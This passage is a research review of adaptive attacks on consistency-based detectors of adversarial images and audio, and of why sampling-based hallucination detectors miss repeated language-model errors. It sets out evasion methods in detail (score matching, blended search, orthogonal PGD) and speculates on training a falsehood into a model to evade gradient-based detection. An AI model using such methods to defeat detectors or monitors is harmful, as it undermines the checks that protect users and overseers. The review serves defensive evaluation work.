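Score matching fixes s₂ but does nothing directly about s₁, so some of the images still moved too much under noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the matching objective over the detector's noise:

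E‖z(x′ + δ) − z(xₜ)‖².

The classifier was again wrong every time, and the detector caught none of the attacked images, so it was now more likely to flag an untouched picture than an attacked one. The last row of the invented table suggests why. An ordinary picture loses a little of its lead under noise. This objective pulls the attacked image's noisy scores towards the full, noise-free scores of xₜ, so the attacked image may lose even less.

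| Attack (best CIFAR-10 network, limit 8/255) | Share detected |
|---|---|
| PGD | 99.1% |
| PGD averaged over noise | 71.4% |
| Score matching, against ten noise sources | 10% |
| Score matching, against one noise source | 17% |
| Score matching averaged over noise | 0% |

The second and last attacks use the same technique to handle the detector's randomness and differ only in their objective, which accounts for the drop from 71.4% to 0%. Knowing that an attack "averaged over the noise" is therefore not enough to judge whether it was a strong attack.

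Hosseini and colleagues had already published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* in July 2019, five months after the first version of the original paper. Their "logit mimicry" also gives adversarial images the scores of ordinary ones. The statistical test then detected at most 2.2% of the adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 5%. They trained new detectors to defend against the attack, but an adapted version of the attack evaded those too. The result is unlikely to depend on a detail of one implementation, because two groups reached nearly the same result separately.

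### What carries over to other stability tests

If an attacked image has the same scores as some ordinary image, with and without noise, any test computed from those scores must treat the two alike. This is the equal-scores argument from the previous section, but score matching now gives the attacker a practical way to produce such an image. Replacing the average shift with another statistic of the same scores would not help, and neither would drawing more noise.

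Many other stability tests are easier to evade than this one because they check only whether the output changes. The over-confident image in the second row keeps its wrong label under noise, so a detector that counted label changes would miss it. Count-based semantic entropy has the same gap because it has no term like s₂ to flag unusually high confidence. The attack that Roth and colleagues tried would already have the right objective against such detectors, since it would only need the wrong output to keep its lead under noise.

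Researchers still propose noise tests without trying attacks of this kind. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a test that adds noise to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs and flags an image if the network's prediction moves by more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean images. Averaged over three networks, three datasets and four standard attacks, the test caught 94.8% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. But the attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so they probably left the images close to the decision boundary, where noise most easily restores the original label.

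Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say an adaptive attack on their method is impossible to craft, and they did not test one. They argue that an attack that survives noise is hard to make, but Tramèr and colleagues made one for every image they tried. The medical classifiers also choose between only two classes, healthy and diseased, so an attacker would have to match only one number instead of ten. The published results don't show how often the method would detect an adaptive attack, and the 94.8% figure is a poor guide to that rate.

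*AEGIS* (2026) replaces noise with random flips, warps, blurring and compression, and checks whether the network's internal features stay stable as well as its predictions. Matching the final scores might therefore not be enough to evade it. The attacker could extend the objective to the internal features, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as effective against many detectors. However, each added requirement uses up some of the small change that the attacker is allowed to make to the image.

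*FPT-Noise* (2025) describes earlier work on models that process images and text together, in which attacked images showed the opposite anomaly, moving unusually little under small noise and becoming unstable only under large noise. A detector that flags only too much movement would miss these "falsely stable" images. A second threshold for too little movement might catch some of the images from the final attack by Tramèr and colleagues, but an attacker who knew about both thresholds could aim for the ordinary amount of movement. *FPT-Noise* also reports that the earlier check for false stability separated attacked images from clean ones poorly, especially when the classes were fine-grained.

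### What depended on gradients and access

Both successful attacks assumed white-box access, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute exact gradients. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested attacks without this access. Their attacker had some of the defended classifier's training data and labelled it by querying the classifier. The attacker then trained a substitute network on the labelled data, attacked the substitute with standard methods, and tried the resulting images on the defended classifier.

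The test by Roth and colleagues offered some protection against the strongest of these methods. Compared with no defence, it raised the share of attack images handled correctly by an average of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Mahmood and colleagues used thresholds that also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about 21 points. They suggest that part of the benefit came from depriving the attacker of data, because a flagged image has no class label and is useless for training the substitute.

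These gains are probably an upper estimate of the protection secrecy provides. The attacker did not try to match scores on the substitute, so the images, though made on a different network, were still the kind the test was built to catch: over-confident or near the decision boundary. An attacker can also estimate gradients without a substitute, using the classifier's outputs for many slightly different queries. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that optimization without gradients is often enough to break an image defence. But randomness makes this harder, and Mahmood and colleagues left such attacks out because they perform poorly when the defence adds even a little noise.

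The attacks also needed expertise, though AI agents can now do some of this work. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks had to be designed by hand for each defence and that no automated tool could replace this work. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave AI agents the code of published defences and asked for working attacks. The agents, using models that are now more than a year old, broke 37% of the real-world defences.

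A stronger classifier might hinder attackers more than secrecy would. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is hard to make an image copy the scores of another class when the network has been trained on adversarial examples. They expect score matching to fail on such a network but leave open how well the noise test would work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still describes adversarial examples as an unsolved problem, so the stronger classifier would also have weaknesses.

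An attacker loses some advantages when moving from images to text. Words are hard to change gradually, and a language-model detector may sample whole answers and group them by meaning, two steps that have no exact gradient. An input attacker who can only send prompts to a commercial model is therefore closer to the position that Mahmood and colleagues studied. Most of these obstacles disappear for a model-side attacker, who has the weights and can change them by tiny amounts.

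## Controlled attacks on other image and speech consistency tests

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers attacked five consistency tests that work differently from the one by Roth and colleagues, which might have failed because of its particular design. One of the five adds a requirement that seems to conflict with stability under noise, and another compares part of a recording with the whole. The other three disturb the picture, disturb the network or use a second network. Attackers with full access to the model and the detector evaded each test in more than 90% of attempts. Where researchers measured it, the change to the input had to be between 12% larger and about five times as large as without a detector.

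### Stable under noise but close to a boundary

An attacker can beat a simple noise test by pushing an image so deep into the wrong class that noise no longer changes its label. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, pointed out that ordinary images don't lie that deep in their own class. Random noise rarely changes their labels, but a deliberate attack changes them in a few steps. The paper's detector therefore checks for both properties.

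The first check adds Gaussian noise ε to the image x and measures

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + ε)‖₁,

where h(x) is the list of class probabilities and the bars mean the sum of the absolute changes. The second check attacks the image itself and counts the gradient steps K needed to change its label. The detector rejects the image if Δ or K is too large.

The two checks looked hard to pass together. Yu and colleagues optimized 1,000 ImageNet pictures to pass the noise check. After about 100 steps, the attacked pictures were as stable as ordinary ones, but from then on relabeling them also took more steps. By 400 steps, the typical step counts of attacked and ordinary pictures hardly overlapped.

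Yu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack with four loss terms. One rewarded the wrong label, one rewarded stability under noise, and two rewarded closeness to a boundary. At a 20% false-positive rate, the detector still caught at least 49% of the attacked images on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-10. When the optimizer took small steps on ImageNet, the noise check caught 58.5% of the images and the count of steps to a chosen class caught 20.5%. With larger steps, the noise check caught 6.6% and the step count caught 72.4%. Yu and colleagues saw this as a fundamental trade-off for the attacker but did not claim that the detector was unbreakable.

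Tramèr and colleagues suspected the attack instead, because its four terms are hard to minimize together and the first could easily outweigh the rest. They also noticed that two versions of the attack, which normally perform within a few percentage points of each other, had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. They traced the gap to the code. Standard PGD uses only the sign of each part of the gradient, so all its steps have the same size. This version used the raw gradient, which can be as large as 1 when the network is unsure and below 0.00001 when it is confident. The detector counted steps with the same code, so K partly measured confidence instead of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have made a better detector.

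Their own attack used no combined loss:

1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD to make a confidently misclassified image x′.
2. Blend it with the original picture, x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x, and test the blend on both checks.
3. If the blend is stable but too far from a boundary, move towards the original. If it is close to a boundary but unstable, move towards x′. Halve the remaining range each time.
4. If a blend fails both checks, start again with a new x′.

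This search cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. Images that pass both checks therefore exist for nearly every picture, and the trade-off came from how Yu and colleagues searched for them. But both groups allowed each colour value to change by up to a tenth of its full range, which often leaves visible marks. Tramèr and colleagues also left open how well the detector would work with a correct step count.

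### Part of a recording against the whole

An attack on a speech recognizer adds faint sound to a recording so that the system transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. The detector in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) transcribes the first part of the clip separately, without adding noise, and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two nearly match for ordinary speech. The attacker has tuned the added sound to the whole clip, so cutting the clip should spoil the effect.

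The test's weakness is that an attacker can try to make the full clip produce a false sentence and the shortened clip produce the start of that same sentence. If the attacker wants the transcript "the meeting starts at nine", the shortened clip only has to produce "the meeting". The original evaluation included an attack with almost exactly these two goals, but it had a low success rate. Tramèr and colleagues found this suspicious because the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the added sound, and an attacker who can drown out the recording should always succeed eventually. They could not locate the error because the attack's code was not public.

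They rewrote the attack with the same two goals, and it worked. They steered the shortened clip towards the start of the target sentence, because steering it towards the start of the current full transcript, which changes during the search, would have made the two goals conflict.

The detector can also choose the cut at random, between 20% and 80% of the way through the clip. Tramèr and colleagues optimized for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% together, and the attack also worked for the cuts in between. Every clip produced the target sentence and passed the detector. Choosing at random among such similar checks helped the defender very little, raising the median size of the largest change to the sound wave from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 levels.

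### Squeezed copies and stacked tests

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, remove image detail that an attacker might exploit. The classifier gives label probabilities for the original image, a copy with fewer colours, and a smoothed copy in which each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood. The detector's score is the largest distance between any two of these three sets of probabilities. Suppose the original gets 90% for "3" and 10% for "8", and the smoothed copy gets 70% and 30%. The distance between them is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3076 that worked best on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

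Xu and colleagues claimed success only against static attacks. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives detection accuracies against the Carlini–Wagner attack of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

Within months, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) described an adaptive attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They followed the gradients of the original image and the smoothed copy together. The copy with fewer colours gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually rounds to the same colour. They left this copy out of the gradient and tested each intermediate image on the full detector. They found an undetected, misclassified version of every picture they tried. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the untouched pictures.

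The attack did need larger changes. He and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10. These figures are upper limits on what an attacker needs. Beating the colour reduction alone took 0.945 on CIFAR-10, more than beating the whole detector. An image that beats the whole detector will nearly always beat the colour reduction too, so the search must have missed some smaller changes.

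Feature squeezing can also fail against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) evaded the detector by running existing attacks at stronger settings. Yu and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet when they allowed the larger, often visible changes. They tested two attacks that didn't take the detector into account. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 67.2% of the images from a PGD attack but only 2.0% from an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, which pushed images further into the wrong class. This is probably because feature squeezing compares probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Once a wrong label's probability is close to 100%, small disturbances barely change it. Roth and colleagues instead used raw scores, in which excess confidence remains visible.

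Xu et al. had combined two kinds of squeezing, hoping each would catch attacks the other missed. He et al. tested the same idea on two other combinations. The first was a set of 21 networks, 20 of them trained on different groups of digits, which treats disagreement among the networks as a sign of attack. For every picture, the attacker got all the relevant networks to agree on a chosen wrong digit, using 81% more distortion than it took to fool a single network.

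The second combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. Images made to fool only one detector also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. A defender who multiplied the three miss rates would therefore overestimate the protection.

Combining tests helps against static attacks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, found that no single transformation caught every kind of attack. They trained a network to weigh the results of nine transformations, and it clearly outperformed each one alone. But they used three standard attacks, so their results don't show how well the network would detect attacks optimized against all nine transformations.

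### Randomness inside the network

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) describes the test that, of the five, is most like resampling a language model. The test leaves the picture unchanged and runs it through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, a technique called dropout. If the predictions vary too much, the detector flags the picture. Combined with a second measure, which checks whether the network's internal features resemble those of its training images, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more in some cases.

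Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors and found that the one based on dropout was the most effective. With 30 runs per image, it caught 75% of the adversarial images their standard attack produced on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an eleventh class and steered the image away from it. The detector still caught 60% of the images. Its score is calculated from probabilities that vary enormously in size during the search, so no fixed weight could balance the score against the attack's other goals. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the detector's score from the loss. They froze a set of random versions of the network and looked for an image that every version gave the same wrong label. If enough versions agree, a new random version will probably agree too. This attack evaded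 the detector 98% of the time.

The attack on dropout also needed much more distortion, 3.68 instead of 2.05 on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distortion, 1.1, was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction for research. The same study included a detector that blurs the image in a fixed way. The attacker could treat the blur as one more layer of the network, and beating it took no extra distortion. With dropout, the attacker had to find an image that fooled a whole population of networks.

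For the same reason, keeping the weights secret added little protection. On MNIST, images made using one network's weights evaded the detector on a network trained on different data 90% of the time. Increasing the distortion by another 15% raised this to 98%. Later, Yu and colleagues attacked a slightly modified version of the full detector, with both of its measures, on CIFAR-10. At a 10% false-positive rate, detection fell from 58.7% to 9.0% under one attack and to 0.9% under another.

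### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Several of the unsuccessful attacks combined the classifier's loss and the detector's score with a fixed weight. If the weight on the detector is too low, the detector catches the image, and if it is too high, the attack uses up the permitted change on evading the detector while the classifier still labels the image correctly. The best weight can also shift during the search.

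Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) found a general way around this in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Each step of their attack targets the classifier if the image doesn't yet have the wrong label, and the detector otherwise. The attack also removes the part of each step that would undo progress against the other. For example, suppose the step (3, −1) would lower the detector's score fastest and the direction (0, 1) strengthens the wrong label. The −1 would weaken that label, so the attack moves by (3, 0) instead.

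They used it on a detector that Tian and colleagues had published the same year. This detector compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second network, which first applies a wavelet transform to separate the image's coarse patterns from its fine detail. Tian and colleagues expected attacked images to lie near sharply curved parts of the class boundary, where a slightly different boundary would give a different label. The lowest AUROC they reported for any attack was 0.95.

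Bryniarski and colleagues obtained the original code and trained models. They counted an attack as successful only if the image got a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector missed it. With changes of at most 0.01 of the pixel range and a 5% false-positive rate, the original evaluation implied a success rate of at most 9%, but the new attack succeeded 93.1% of the time. When the limit was raised to 0.031 (about 8/255), it succeeded every time, and it still succeeded 98.4% of the time when the detector was set to reject half of all ordinary images. Attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on a single GPU.

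### What the attacks cost

| Test | Result before the successful attack | Result under adaptive attack | Added cost to the attacker | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise stability and closeness to a boundary | At least 49% caught on ImageNet, 37% on CIFAR-10 | None caught; accuracy under 1% on ImageNet, 0% on CIFAR-10 | None beyond the original limit | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Start of a recording against the whole | Low success for adaptive attacks | None caught | Median change 46 instead of 41 | Tramèr and colleagues |
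| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 98.8% accuracy, static attack | All evaded | Distortion 4.76 instead of 1.38 | He and colleagues |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% accuracy, static attack | All evaded | Distortion 0.601 instead of 0.214 | He and colleagues |
| Dropout disagreement, MNIST | 75% caught, static attack | 98% evaded | Distortion 3.68 instead of 2.05 | Carlini and Wagner |
| Dropout disagreement, CIFAR-10 | 95% caught, static attack | 98% evaded | Distortion 1.1, about five times as much | Carlini and Wagner |
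| Second network with a wavelet transform | AUROC 0.95 on the worst attack | 93% evaded at limit 0.01, 100% at 0.031 | Not measured | Bryniarski and colleagues |

The distortion figures come from different networks and kinds of attack, so they give only a rough ranking of the detectors. For example, the attacks by He and colleagues could produce any wrong label, whereas those by Carlini and Wagner had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder.

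How much the extra distortion matters depends on whether anyone looks at the image. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distortion of about 3.8. By that standard, the average attack on feature squeezing was visible, although He and colleagues described the change as small. Its distortion was 4.76, which is a typical change of about 17% of the full range in every pixel. On CIFAR-10, even the fivefold increase for dropout comes to only about 5 out of 255 per colour value, so evading a detector can require large changes to simple digits but only small changes to photographs.

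### Newer stability detectors

Some later detectors change the input in more elaborate ways. In *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) use an image generator to edit features that shouldn't affect the label, such as the smile in a portrait when the task is to identify the person. This resembles rewording a question while keeping its meaning. They report detection rates of 90% to 100% and say that their tests included attackers who knew the detector. Testing against informed attackers gives better evidence than a static test, but Roth and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did this too, and others later broke their detectors.

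Since 2024, developers of these tests have mostly reported results on standard attacks. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) describes a detector that repeatedly blanks out a small share of an image, chosen by its gradients, and has a second model fill in the gaps. It then measures how far the pixels and class scores drift from the original. The average AUROC was 99.83% on MNIST, 97.81% on CIFAR-10 and 94.47% on CIFAR-100. The paper lists standard attacks such as PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and its summary of further tests covers attack strength and generalization but no attack aimed at the detector.

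Long and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument from the theory of stable systems. The argument assumes that restoring an attacked image pulls it towards its true label while the disturbance follows the false one. An adaptive attacker would look for an image whose false label survives the restoration, and the argument gives no reason to think such images are rare.

*AEGIS* (June 2026) covers a wider range of attacks. It reports an average AUROC of 91.8% on five kinds of attack. The AUROC fell to 86.5% on what the paper calls zero-day attacks, which combined PGD with rotation and scaling and were not used in the detector's training. It was between 88.2% and 91.2% on images made on other networks.

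A zero-day attack in this sense is new to the detector, but the attacker hasn't optimized it against the detector's score. Two of the detector's five measures count label changes, which give no gradient, so an adaptive attacker would need to optimize the class probabilities instead.

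## Measurements without an adversary: errors that language models repeat

The attackers in the last two sections had to construct inputs whose wrong labels stayed stable. Language models also give stable wrong answers to ordinary questions, and a detector that measures agreement misses these errors even without an attack.

### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors directly. They first took the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next word. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5 and used two-way entailment to check whether each had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 did, and inconsistent otherwise.

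Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio of their probabilities, which raises the wrong answer's share to 94%. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer rises from 3.5% to 40%. SelfCheckGPT samples at temperature 1, so it could expose some errors that this definition treats as self-consistent.

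Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. In an invented example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 and 50, the self-consistent share rises from 14% to 33%.

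The share also seems to depend on the task. Pawar and colleagues found zero entropy far more often among hallucinated financial summaries than among wrong trivia answers, although their grouping method hid some of the variation in the summaries.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key probably explain only a small part of the trend, although they would also look like self-consistent errors and would persist as models improved. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. If the key were often wrong, the two models would more often give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

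### How detectors score on repeated errors

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. The two sets had the same number of errors, all self-consistent in one and all inconsistent in the other, and both also included correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
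|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to collapse on these errors, because the researchers selected them with nearly the same sampling procedure that the detector uses. This selection also explains how a detector can do worse than guessing. If every error has an entropy of 0 and 27% of the correct answers have a higher entropy, the errors tie with 73% of the correct answers and rank below the rest. The AUROC is then 0.73 ÷ 2, or about 0.36, the lowest score in the table.

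The results for the other detectors are more informative because nobody used their signals to select the errors. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes stayed well above chance. The model's activations therefore carry some information about these errors that its sampled answers do not.

These figures also show how the mix of errors affects a detector's overall score. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, it scores 0.77 overall when 30% of the errors are self-consistent and 0.63 when 60% are. A shift in this mix could explain part of the gap between early and later results for semantic entropy, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

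### Fabrications that follow other fabrications

In a long answer, one invented claim often leads to another. Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, write at length about factual topics. A Claude model with web search then split each answer into claims and marked the ones it could not support. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims after an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of the claims after a supported one.

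Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy is "blind" to the later fabrications, using 25 separate answers to each prompt. For each unsupported claim, a natural language inference model classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score was the entropy of the answers' distribution across these three categories.

| Model size (billions) | First fabrications | Mean entropy | Fabrications directly following | Mean entropy |
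|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 763 | 0.365 | 4,588 | 0.264 |
| 1.7 | 737 | 0.296 | 2,754 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 708 | 0.306 | 2,110 | 0.203 |
| 8 | 650 | 0.255 | 1,448 | 0.167 |

For comparison, 25 answers split 22 to 3 have an entropy of 0.37, and a 24-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.17. Even the first fabrications therefore produced little disagreement on this measure. The later ones had 28% to 34% lower entropy, and there were nearly four times as many.

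The test includes no supported claims, so it does not give a miss rate or an AUROC. If true claims also score lower later in an answer, the detector might rank late claims as accurately as early ones.

The scoring method may also explain some of the drop. Suppose a model invents a scientist and then a prize for her. If none of the other 25 answers mentions the prize, the inference model may place all 25 in the "neither" group, which makes the entropy 0. SelfCheckGPT's Yes/No variant should score the same claim near 1, its maximum, because no sample supports it. Chakrabarti attributes the low entropy to the model's growing confidence once it has committed to a fabrication, but the 25 comparison answers start again from the prompt and do not contain that fabrication. Chakrabarti leaves open a direct comparison with SelfCheckGPT, which would help show whether sampling in general fails on these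 claims or only this way of scoring them.

### Errors that rewording cures

Repeating one prompt cannot expose an error that depends on the prompt's wording. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separated such errors from those that persist however the question is asked. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, each in 30 rewordings, with several instructions and five sampling settings.

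They call a wrong answer to the original question a "semantic illusion" if any other version of the question gets the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version gets a confident wrong answer. (Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, which is nearly the opposite.) If no version gets the right answer but at least one gets an admission of doubt, they put the question in a third category, expressed uncertainty.

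When the instructions asked only for an answer, some change of version corrected the answer for 62% of the wrongly answered questions. Another 36% were answered confidently and wrongly in every version, and the remaining 2% drew an admission of doubt. Kim and colleagues assembled the question set for the study, so these percentages do not estimate how common each type is in ordinary use.

Adding one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut the share of confident, persistent errors from 36% to 4%, while the share with expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The model could therefore express doubt, when invited, about many of the questions it had persistently got wrong. These figures make that signal look more reliable than it is, because one admission of doubt among many versions was enough to move a question out of the persistent group.

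Even for the typical "curable" error, only 17% of the rewordings got the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama, so a majority vote over rewordings would usually still choose a wrong answer. But a detector needs only some disagreement. If each rewording independently had a 13% chance of getting the right answer, at least one of five would do so 50% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time.

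A persistent error in this study is always wrong, but it need not be the same wrong answer each time. A model that names a different wrong author for every rewording belongs in this group, and a consistency detector could catch it easily. Combining these categories with the definition of self-consistent errors gives four cases:

| Behaviour of the wrong answer | Resampling one prompt | Rewording the prompt |
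|---|---|---|
| Changes between samples of one prompt | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Stable on one prompt, corrected by some rewordings | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Stable on one prompt, replaced by other wrong answers under rewording | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The same under every wording | Misses it | Misses it |

The last case is the only one that no detector can catch by comparing answers to different versions of the same question. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as the model's activations, a second model or a document.

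Kim and colleagues also ran seven published uncertainty-based detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, giving them only the original question. On average, the detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the curable ones, so persistence alone made no clear difference. They missed 50% of the few persistent errors that remained after the model had been invited to express doubt, while the rate for curable errors stayed at 36%. Results varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 25 to 34 percentage points. The miss rates also cover only wrong answers, so a detector can lower its rate by flagging more answers, whether right or wrong.

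Within this group, detectors that read internal states caught persistent errors best, and those that relied on doubt expressed in the text caught them worst. Tan and colleagues, using probes, also found a usable signal inside the model when its answers agreed.

### Gradient sensitivity

A newer method looks for that internal signal without labelled examples. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, study "stubborn hallucinations", wrong answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly. They hypothesize that a fact learned from many different contexts lies in a flat region of the loss (the number that training reduces), where small changes to the weights barely affect it. An error memorized from a few noisy examples should instead lie in a steep, narrow valley.

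Measuring this curvature directly is expensive, so the method estimates it from gradients:

1. Take the model's answer and pick out the name that carries the fact, such as "Christopher Nolan" in "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan".
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on that name, using the weights in the model's last block of layers. It gives the direction and rate at which changes to those weights would affect the loss.
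3. Add random noise to the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model, and compute the gradient again as g′.
4. Calculate the score S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

The first factor is the length of the original gradient, and the second measures how far noise turns it. If the length is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.2. If the length is 5 and the cosine is 0.4, the score is 3.0, and the answer is more suspect. The method still tests stability under noise, but for a gradient instead of an answer.

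For the main test, Liew and colleagues kept only questions on which five samples at temperature 1 showed high agreement. The detector then had to distinguish consistent errors from consistent correct answers.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Count-based semantic entropy (AUROC) | Gradient sensitivity (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
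| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The gain over the better version of semantic entropy ranges from less than 0.01 to 0.19. The AUROCs for entropy are also higher than they should be on repeated errors. If all samples agreed on every question, count-based entropy would always be 0 and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. An AUROC of 0.76 means that the samples disagreed on some questions, so not all of these questions fall in the detector's blind spot.

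TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, is a harder test even without any filtering by agreement. Semantic entropy scored between 0.42 and 0.55 on three models, and gradient sensitivity between 0.66 and 0.70. The improvement is useful but hard to reconcile with the theory, because a popular misconception appears in many contexts and the model should have learned it in much the same way as a fact.

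Some direct evidence supports the geometric account. On 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, the main measure of curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors, and it correlated strongly with the detector's score (0.855). Differences in ordinary confidence could explain part of this. At the model's output, the gradient for an answer is proportional to one minus its probability, so an answer with a probability of 85% produces 15 times the gradient of one at 99%. The curvature also shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. Liew and colleagues admitted any answer with a probability above 80%, so confidence could have differed this much between the facts and the errors.

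The size of the noise raises a similar doubt. The theory assumes a small disturbance, but at the default setting the noise added to Llama 3 8B was about 14 times as large as the representation of the question. Across the range tested, a thousandfold increase in noise changed the AUROC on that model by less than 0.03. The researchers conclude that the valleys are a large-scale feature of the loss. Another possible explanation is that much of the detector's performance comes from the length of the original gradient, which does not depend on noise.

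The advantage also depends on how one labels answers. On the unfiltered datasets, gradient sensitivity had the highest AUROC in all 12 comparisons when judging correctness by similarity of meaning, and in six when judging it by word overlap. The method needs access to the model's weights, works best when the answer contains a name, and may flag rare facts that the model has memorized from few examples.

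Those experiments used models that nobody had altered to deceive the detector. If, as the theory holds, facts lie in flat regions because they appeared in many contexts during training, an attacker might be able to put a falsehood in one by training the model on it in many contexts too.

### Does post-training make answers more alike?

Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and training on human preferences, could add to these errors by making a model's answers less varied. Tan and colleagues suggest supervised training and misconceptions in the training data as possible causes, and call for controlled experiments. They could not separate the two because all nine models they compared were already instruction-tuned.

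Two results from earlier sections suggest this effect but do not measure it. *The Alignment Paradox* reports weak scores for agreement without an untuned model for comparison, and the Lyme disease example from Ganesh and colleagues is a single question.

A proper test would put the same questions to a model before and after post-training, at the same temperature, and count both the errors and how many of them repeat. Measuring only the variety of answers would not be enough, because variety would fall whether post-training moved scattered answers to the correct one, which would help users, or to a wrong one, which would create the errors that sampling misses.

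### From missed errors to evasion

Nobody in these studies was trying to get past the detector, and the models made their errors on benchmark questions chosen for other reasons. A high miss rate therefore does not measure how often an attacker would evade detection. An attacker might succeed more often by searching for weak points, or less often if the model does not already repeat the falsehood they want.

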